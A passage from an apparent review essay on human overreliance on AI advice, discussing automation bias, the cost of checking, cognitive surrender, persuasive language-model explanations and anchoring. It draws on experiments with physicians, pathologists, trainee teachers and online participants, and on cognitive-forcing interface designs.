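| 99% | 10 | 10% | 0.8 | 9.2 | 8% |

When accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the machine makes half as many errors, but more of them get past the physician (38 instead of 28) because she checks much less. At 99%, only about nine get past her, which is clearly better for patients as a group. But each of the ten wrong printouts then has a 92% chance of going unnoticed. Whether better accuracy reduces the number of uncaught errors depends on how quickly checking declines.

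The table also assumes that the physician recognises errors equally well however rare they are, which is probably too optimistic. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants supervised an automated system while also tracking a target and managing fuel. They were much worse at detecting the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When supervision was their only task, they detected failures well. Because the study compared constant reliability with changing reliability, it is more direct evidence that a steady record can lower monitoring than that high accuracy can.

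Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias even when people had only one task, which goes against the idea that complacency requires a competing task. They linked the bias to mental load in general, and especially to how hard it is to verify what the system has done. A physician whose only task is reading tracings could still miss an error if checking each printout required laborious measurement.

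### From decision aids to language models

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in 2012, when the systems studied were mostly alarms, cockpit aids and conventional diagnostic software. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews such as this one found that complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure increased reliance, while confidence in one's own decision reduced it. Experience could also reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

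Romeo and Conti's own review covers 35 experimental and quantitative studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. It adds several factors to the older list, including how much users know about AI and how complex its explanations are. Explanations often failed to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, and both highly technical and overly simple ones could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Putting more effort into verifying recommendations did reduce complacency about wrong ones. Romeo and Conti treat bias and complacency as one phenomenon, so their conclusions do not show which part of the attentional process this effort improves.

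A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice from a language model harms diagnosis. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The researchers gave 22 of the physicians recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases, and gave the other 22 the unaltered recommendations.

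Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. They could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

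These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors.

The trial's report attributes this loss to automation bias, a stronger conclusion than the design supports. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group did not get. A physician who spotted and rejected a wrong recommendation could still score below a colleague who had received the right diagnosis. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool) as possible mechanisms, but the main outcomes are accuracy scores, which cannot distinguish these mechanisms from one another or from inattention.

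### Is it a bias to follow a system that is usually right?

A person who checks a reliable system only occasionally will miss some of its errors, even if that is a sensible use of time. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore argued that researchers should not call an operator complacent for missing a failure unless they can show that the operator monitored the system less than an ideal observer would have. Guo and colleagues' benchmark for reliance is based on the same idea. Skitka's results lend the argument some support, because students with the imperfect computer made more correct responses overall than students without it.

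But those students knew that the gauges and the map never erred, so following the computer was the worse choice whenever it contradicted them. By checking every instruction, the students could have kept the computer's benefits and avoided commission errors. The objection would still hold if checking would have made them worse at their other tasks. But there is little sign that neglecting the gauges helped them elsewhere. Students with the computer did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they found the experiment just as difficult and effortful, although a small advantage could have gone undetected in a sample of 80.

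Most workplaces have no instrument that is always right. A physician who doubts a recommendation from ChatGPT has to consult textbooks, colleagues and her own memory, all of which can be wrong too, and at some point another check is no longer worth the time. For cases like hers, it seems best to use "automation bias" to mean substituting advice for one's own search, and to decide separately whether the substitution was a mistake. The next section, on effort, discusses how people decide when to stop checking.

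### Alerts, displays and staffing

Individuals have lapses of attention, but designers and managers determine much of what competes for that attention. An alert draws attention to a problem that the system has detected, but people who are used to alerts may take their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong. This assumption leads to omission errors when the system has missed a problem.

Asking people to check does not necessarily help. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the simulator task alone or in pairs, all with the automated aid. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction from the computer. Neither this prompt nor telling students beforehand that they must verify every instruction significantly changed the number of omission or commission errors. Teaching students about both kinds of error and how to prevent them lowered the average number of commission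 errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a trained person an occasion to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid fails to alert them to a problem.

Putting the contrary evidence near the advice may not be enough either. In the simulator, students overlooked gauges that were on the same screen as the computer's messages. In Skitka's scenarios, students weighed the two sources sensibly after stating what each one recommended. Requiring users to enter the gauge reading themselves would come closer to those conditions than just displaying it.

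*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes organisations as well as individuals as favouring a system's output even when other information contradicts it. An organisation could assign a second person to watch the system, but pairs in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student monitored the same display while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment included only 48 pairs and 48 single students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. People may also try less hard when they share responsibility, which is a social explanation related to conformity and accountability.

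None of these experiments varied caseload or staffing in a real workplace, so any effect of caseload or staffing on attention is an inference from the findings on workload and time pressure. For example, a hospital might buy a machine that interprets electrocardiograms and then double the number of tracings each physician must sign, reasoning that the machine has done most of the work. Each physician would then have half as long to check each tracing for the machine's mistakes, whatever she thinks of its accuracy.

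## Effort: deciding not to check

A physician who signs a printout without looking at the tracing may have skipped it deliberately rather than through inattention, because she judged that looking was not worth two minutes. Whether that was sensible depends on how much effort a check takes and what it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

On average, checking pays if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

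Suppose the ECG machine is wrong 5% of the time when it prints "atrial fibrillation", and the physician would recognise 80% of those errors if she examined the tracing. Each error she acts on costs $500 in harm and further treatment. Examining a tracing takes two minutes of her time, worth $4. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.80 × $500 = $20 on average, five times what it costs. The table below changes one term at a time.

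| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Cost of error | Average saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 80% | $500 | $20 | $4 | Yes |
| More accurate machine | 0.5% | 80% | $500 | $2 | $4 | No |
| Tracing too noisy to read well | 5% | 10% | $500 | $2.50 | $4 | No |
| Less harmful error | 5% | 80% | $50 | $2 | $4 | No |
| Slower check | 5% | 80% | $500 | $20 | $25 | No |

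With the other terms at their starting values, the break-even error rate is 1%. If the machine is wrong less often than that, the physician does better on average by signing without checking.

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose the physician wrongly overrules 2% of the correct readings she checks, and each of these mistakes also costs $500. At the starting values, they cost an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.50 per check, which reduces the saving to $10.50, still more than $4. But if the machine errs only 2% of the time, a check saves $8 and causes $9.80 of new harm, so she should not check even if it takes no time. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed this danger, since participants overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

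People act on these quantities as they perceive them. A physician who thinks the machine errs in 0.5% of cases, when it errs in 5%, will skip a check worth $20. She may also give little weight to harm that falls mostly on the patient, or find close reading so tiring that two minutes of it feel worse than losing $4. Or she may not weigh anything at the time, because she formed a habit years ago of signing without checking and kept it after the hospital bought a worse machine.

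### Making advice easier to check

Many experiments have found that explaining an AI's advice does not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal might get an explanation that listed the calories in each ingredient. To check it, they would have to estimate those numbers themselves. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

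Five studies with 731 participants tested this idea by asking people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. They could therefore discover the error by following the line, without solving the maze.

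The first study, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted route made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had predicted it would help in the medium mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50), which took the most work to solve alone.

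Later studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. One version gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") that participants had to trace themselves. Other versions exposed errors by ending the route line where it hit a wall or turning it blue beyond that point. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. They put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to use or came with hard mazes.

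The effect of money is the best evidence that people were choosing whether to check. The effect of maze size is more ambiguous, because someone who tries to solve a large maze, fails and then accepts a wrong suggestion has overrelied despite trying to check. A harder maze lowers the chance of catching an error as well as increasing the effort of looking for one.

Mazes are also an unusually favourable test of explanations, because a route that goes through a wall is indisputably wrong. Few explanations of a diagnosis or a legal opinion contain errors that are so easy to spot.

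### Cognitive surrender

Using a calculator to do a sum is an example of cognitive offloading. Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who use chatbots often go further, adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and ceasing to reason for themselves. They call this cognitive surrender.

Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has an intuitive answer that is wrong and a correct answer that takes some thought. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

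Participants answered seven such questions. Most could consult an assistant based on the language model GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the intuitive wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, a third of them without the assistant. Those with the assistant opened it for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

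| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The assistant therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. It also raised participants' self-rated confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

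The 79.8% rate overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without the assistant, more than half of people's answers were wrong. If the assistant affected only those who opened it, the 14-point drop in accuracy across all questions amounts to about 27 lost correct answers for every 100 wrong answers it gave. In most other cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it.

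In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On one question that participants answered without the assistant, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit followed 72.3% of the assistant's wrong advice and 67.4% of its right advice, compared with 74.6% and 80.3% among people with unlimited time. Consulting a chatbot takes time, and the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so the time limit may have interfered with using the assistant as well as with checking it.

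In a combined analysis of all three experiments, Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). This analysis compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then answered correctly. Among cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong, time pressure reduced the share who rejected its answer and answered correctly to 6.2%, and the share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose to 13.8%. Part of the apparent rise in surrender may therefore come from people who resisted the advice but could not work out the answer in time.

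They also describe the assistant as a buffer against time pressure. Under the time limit, people who used it often and received right answers scored far higher than people without it. But in the combined data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the assistant and when it was right, so the assistant raised scores but did not reduce the effect of time pressure.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback.

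| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants who received bonuses and feedback were clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. But they were also much better at solving the questions alone, so wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points for the others. This difference could be chance, because the unaided scores are based on one question per person. Even so, there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice relative to working alone.

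This experiment also cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, because participants got both or neither. The two could work differently, because money raises the cost of an error and feedback shows people how often the assistant is wrong.

Across the three experiments, the gap in accuracy between questions with right advice and questions with wrong advice was wider among people who trusted AI more, and narrower among those who scored higher on fluid intelligence or on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the assistant less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong answers. Their enjoyment of thinking may therefore have led them to solve questions alone more than to check the assistant's answers. Participants rated their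 trust after the test, so their experience with the assistant may have affected those ratings.

### A third system of thought or ordinary offloading?

Dual-process theories divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial reasoning that happens outside the brain. They call it offloading when System 3 assists System 2 and surrender when it displaces System 2.

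A simpler explanation, without a third system, is that people expect the assistant to be right and thinking takes effort, so they often hand over the question without checking the answer. This account predicts that people will follow more advice if they trust AI, and less if they are good at such problems, have money at stake or learn that the assistant makes mistakes. The results fit these predictions, although the third experiment did not separate the effect of money from the effect of learning about mistakes.

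The stronger theory needs evidence that people who surrender have stopped evaluating the answer, rather than judging it probably good enough. The experiments do not show this, because Shaw and Nave classified people by their final answers. When someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and rejecting it in favour of the correct answer as offloading. Surrender made up 73.2% of such cases and offloading 19.7%, and in the remaining 7.1% people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one. The surrender category therefore includes anyone who worked through the assistant's rationale and found it convincing, or who decided for good reasons that a check was not worth the effort.

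They argue that the third experiment helps separate the two accounts, because feedback should make people defer less if their deference depends on how accurate the assistant seems. Participants did defer less, following 57.7% of wrong answers instead of 80.0%. The substantial deference that remained is not strong evidence for surrender, because a typical participant could have seen only about three wrong answers, which gave them little to learn from. Some participants may also have suspected an answer was wrong but been unable to find a better one.

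The increase in confidence is also compatible with offloading. Nobody told participants that the assistant would often be wrong, and people have reason to be more confident in a sum after using a calculator. The evidence against offloading would be stronger if people kept accepting answers unchecked when they knew that errors were common, checking was easy and mistakes had serious consequences.

Shaw and Nave write that "cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. In their data, for example, the assistant was right about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% that people averaged alone. Strong reasoners would have scored lower by copying. Participants who had the assistant averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice.

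For now, offloading explains these results well enough. "Surrender" may still be a useful name for offloading without any check, if it does not imply that the person was wrong not to check.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

An explanation can make advice easier to check, as the highlighted routes did in the mazes. But a language model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The explanation takes seconds to read, but a reader may have to look up every fact and test every step to check it.

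Suppose the physician's machine adds a paragraph about irregular intervals and missing waves. She still needs two minutes to compare it with the tracing, so checking still costs $4. But the paragraph sounds expert, and she now thinks the chance of an error is 0.5% instead of 5%. The saving she expects from checking falls from $20 to $2, so she doesn't check. If the machine writes equally convincing paragraphs when it is wrong, its real error rate is still 5%.

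Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people can read a rationale but have no practical way to check it. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each one eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different material with the answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers.

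| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the difference between acceptance of right and wrong answers was larger with every kind of explanation than with none, and it was as large with the full reasoning trace as with arguments on both sides. The group without explanations also had the highest "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong (47.3%). Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than these figures support when they conclude that explanations in favour of the answer and reasoning traces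 are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 percentage points, or about four judgments out of the roughly 100 wrong answers each group judged. The main text reports no significance tests. Arguments on both sides look more promising, because the group that saw them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. An argument against the answer reduces the work of checking, because the reader no longer has to think of possible objections alone.

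Participants seem to have taken a clear rationale as a sign of a correct answer, and they misjudged answers more often when they found the rationale helpful. When they rated a reasoning trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they rated the trace unhelpful, they judged the answer correct 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were right.

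Other experiments fit the worry about fluency better. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions.

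*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions about which to support. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and the innovations came from a health-equity competition run by MIT Solve. Evaluators worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Rationales increased reliance on the recommendations, an effect Lane and Boussioux link to the mental load of rapid screening.

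The extra reliance did not lead to better decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject projects, including some that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

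An evaluator may have less reason to check an algorithm's advice when it recommends rejection. A later reviewer can still stop a weak project that advances, which may embarrass the first evaluator, but probably nobody will find out if a good project is rejected at the first screening. This is only a possible explanation for the asymmetry. The expert panel's verdicts were also judgments, made before anyone knew whether the projects would succeed.

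In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply with some of the AI's recommendations to reject overrode them more often, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. This complicates the claim that rationales replace checking, since a rationale may mislead people who only read it but help those who examine it.

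### Motivation, interfaces and time quotas

People check more when they have more to gain from being right, as the bonuses in the maze experiments showed. But they may also avoid checking because they don't want to know what they would find. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so they were avoiding not only effort but also learning that a profitable decision was unfair.

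The interface determines how much work a check takes. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. In an earlier study that linked to outside sources, people clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways, but a check that takes one click and doesn't interrupt the task clearly takes less effort than searching other websites.

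Explanations partly replaced this checking. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict and its stated certainty, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who also read a justification of the verdict and 55% of those who also read why the AI was uncertain. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used wrong verdicts (35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with a justification and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty). Some people may have needed less evidence because the explanation summarised it well or because its flaws were visible, as several participants reported. Opening fewer documents therefore does not always mean worse judgment.

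Employers can limit the time people have for checking by setting quotas. There is no direct evidence on quotas. The nearest experiments are Shaw and Nave's test, in which a 30-second limit did not lead people to follow more wrong advice, and the rapid screening of innovations, which did not vary the time available. Still, a higher quota leaves less time to check each case. Suppose the physician needs 30 seconds to read and sign a printout and another two minutes to check it against the tracing. If she must sign 40 an hour, signing takes 20 minutes and leaves time to check 20 of them, or half. If the hospital doubles the quota to 80, signing takes 40 minutes and she can check only 10, or one in eight.

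She can still choose which ten to check, and she would do best to pick the ones where a check is likely to prevent the most harm. But because the hospital set a quota, she can no longer decide to check them all, even if every check would save $20 and cost $4 of her time.

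## Order: how advice seen first shapes the judgment that follows

A physician who examines the tracing may still misread it because she saw the printout first. Having read "atrial fibrillation", she looks for an irregular rhythm and may mistake a few early beats for one. Psychologists call this anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. It is the tendency of initial information to influence a later judgment too strongly, whether or not that information is accurate or relevant.

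Unlike automation bias, anchoring can affect a person who searches for information and deliberates, because the advice influences where she starts and what she looks for. Thinking harder may therefore not remove the error.

Suppose a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Without advice she would say 20%, which is correct. But software has already suggested 60%. She thinks this is far too high and decides to ignore it, but she still works downwards from 60% until she reaches a plausible number. Such estimates are difficult, and anything from 10% to 32% looks plausible to her, so she stops at 32%. She believes she has rejected the advice, yet her weight of advice is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.3. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich proposed in 2006 that people often adjust too little because they stop at the edge of the plausible range closest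 to where they started.

The pathologist cannot notice that the advice shifted her judgment, because she never formed the 20% estimate she would have made without it. Researchers can detect the shift only by comparing judgments made with and without advice.

Advice can also change what a person thinks the problem is. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers a scenario about a student who rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes assignments. A misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random. A trainee who reads this first may think about how to get the student to talk without asking whether the student is disengaged.

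### Anchoring among pathologists

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. All but three were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They first made the estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model. Half of the images in each session came with a ten-second countdown.

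The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. Its predictions reduced participants' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of DNA sequencing. They counted an assessment as automation bias when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's prediction and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, participants moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing correct advice.

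The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which this error was impossible. By the same measure, the rate for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study would be only 1.5%.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a statistical model that predicted each expert's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, so the advice counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgment.

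These measures are better at distinguishing large effects on the answer from small ones than at distinguishing mental processes. A pathologist whose answer moves from 24% to 26% after wrong advice can count as a case of automation bias, while one whose answer moves from 5% to 24% does not. Neither measure shows how closely the pathologist examined the image. The researchers regard anchoring as an aspect of automation bias and use one measure of reliance for both when they analyse experience and confidence.

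The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group made the estimates twice without AI. Pathologists' estimates of the same image vary, and a second look may bring them closer to the true percentage. Because the AI's predictions are also related to the true percentage, second estimates could move somewhat toward them even if participants ignored them. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency.

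Averaging two equally good, independent estimates usually improves on either, so giving weight to advice is not an error in itself. Participants still shifted their estimates towards the AI's predictions, though less strongly, when those predictions were further from the truth than their own first estimates. This is better evidence of a bias, but participants had no sure way to know which estimate was worse.

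With the countdown, the weight participants gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 assessments in each condition), but the mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 such cases and their errors varied widely.

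More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 from each of the four experience categories to the next, which implies a gap of about 0.18 between people with under five years of experience and people with over 15. But only two participants had under five years. The scale also treats reliance on good and bad advice the same, so experience may have led people to discount correct predictions too. Participants who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on the AI more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them feel confident.

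### Making people think before they accept advice

If seeing advice first distorts judgment, one remedy is to make people think before they see or accept it. Interface rules and working procedures that do this are called cognitive forcing. Clinicians already used such procedures, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and requirements to rule out an alternative.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with explanations, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. The other three groups had a forcing design:

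- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image, before the suggestion appeared.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the explanations alone, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject those designs.

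The benefit was greater for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. An interface that makes people wait or enter an answer cannot ensure that they use the time to think, so it may help least the people who are least inclined to check advice.

The experiment is less informative about which design to choose. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the results for advice on request are reported together with those for the other forcing designs. These designs require different things of people, and only one makes them commit to an answer.

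### Trainee teachers who judged first

Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers from one Chinese university to three groups, and 218 remained in the main analysis. Each trainee judged 12 classroom scenarios by choosing one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

One group answered, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. A second group saw the recommendation first, answered, and then had a chance to reconsider. A third group had no AI. Half of the recommendations matched the panel's answer, and half contained a plausible teaching error.

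When the recommendations were misleading, 53.5% of final answers were correct among people who judged first, compared with 37.3% among those who saw the recommendation first. People who judged first copied the misleading plan and rationale in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the recommendation first. The group without AI did about as well as those who judged first and better than those who saw the recommendation first.

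When the recommendations were correct, the groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest disadvantage from judging first remains possible. After adjustment for earlier performance, the group that judged first had 0.82 times the other group's odds of answering correctly (95% interval 0.60 to 1.13).

The results fit an anchoring explanation, because people who had already interpreted the scenario had something to compare the recommendation with. But people who judged first also had to produce an answer without help, and may have felt committed to it. Any of these differences could have reduced the recommendation's influence on them.

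### Face matching with delayed advice

Kokje and colleagues ran three online experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The researchers used a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and could request it for the others, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for its verdict, because they sometimes made mistakes without asking. When it was wrong, not asking kept them from being misled. When they asked, they were more likely to agree with the AI than when its verdict appeared automatically.

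The second experiment always showed the AI's verdict but let people request a score for how similar the faces were, which they did in 12.6% of cases. This time, people who requested the score were less likely to follow the AI, which suggests they requested it because they doubted the verdict. Again, showing the information only on request did not significantly improve accuracy.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from their accuracy when the verdict appeared with the photographs.

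That average combines gains and losses. The published shares of each type of decision imply that when the AI was right, final accuracy was 95.7% for people who answered first and 94.0% for people who saw the verdict immediately. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 72%, respectively. So answering first made people worse at avoiding the AI's errors, the opposite of what happened with the trainee teachers.

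People showed little overreliance on the AI, so answering first could do little to reduce it. On pairs that the AI got wrong, people's unaided first answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for answers given with the wrong verdict in view. But people who answered first saw the wrong verdict after each correct answer, and they gave up 16% of those answers. When their first answer matched the AI's mistake, they saw no verdict and had nothing to prompt them to reconsider. These figures are less certain than those for correct verdicts because each condition included only three wrong verdicts per participant.

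### Prompts after an AI has drafted the work

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied forcing in AI-assisted writing. The 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was for use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. Because all participants had read the AI's work before this step, the experiment tested whether a question can reduce the influence of advice that people have already seen.

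The group asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and the group asked about changes to a critical step overlooked the most. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance. The paper concludes that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance, but the raw results support this only in comparison with the question about a critical step, because neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked to proceed.

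A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks seems to point the other way. In that model, asking about assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the group without a prompt. But the model's estimates reverse the raw ranking of all four groups, and they show a higher likelihood of accurate feedback on the tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. Both reversals would make sense if the model had mistakenly used inaccurate feedback as the outcome. The prompt would then have raised the odds of accurate feedback to about 2.2 times the odds without a prompt.

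Participants rated the combination of both prompts as most helpful for giving feedback, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, users' ratings were a poor guide to what worked.

### Why the results differ

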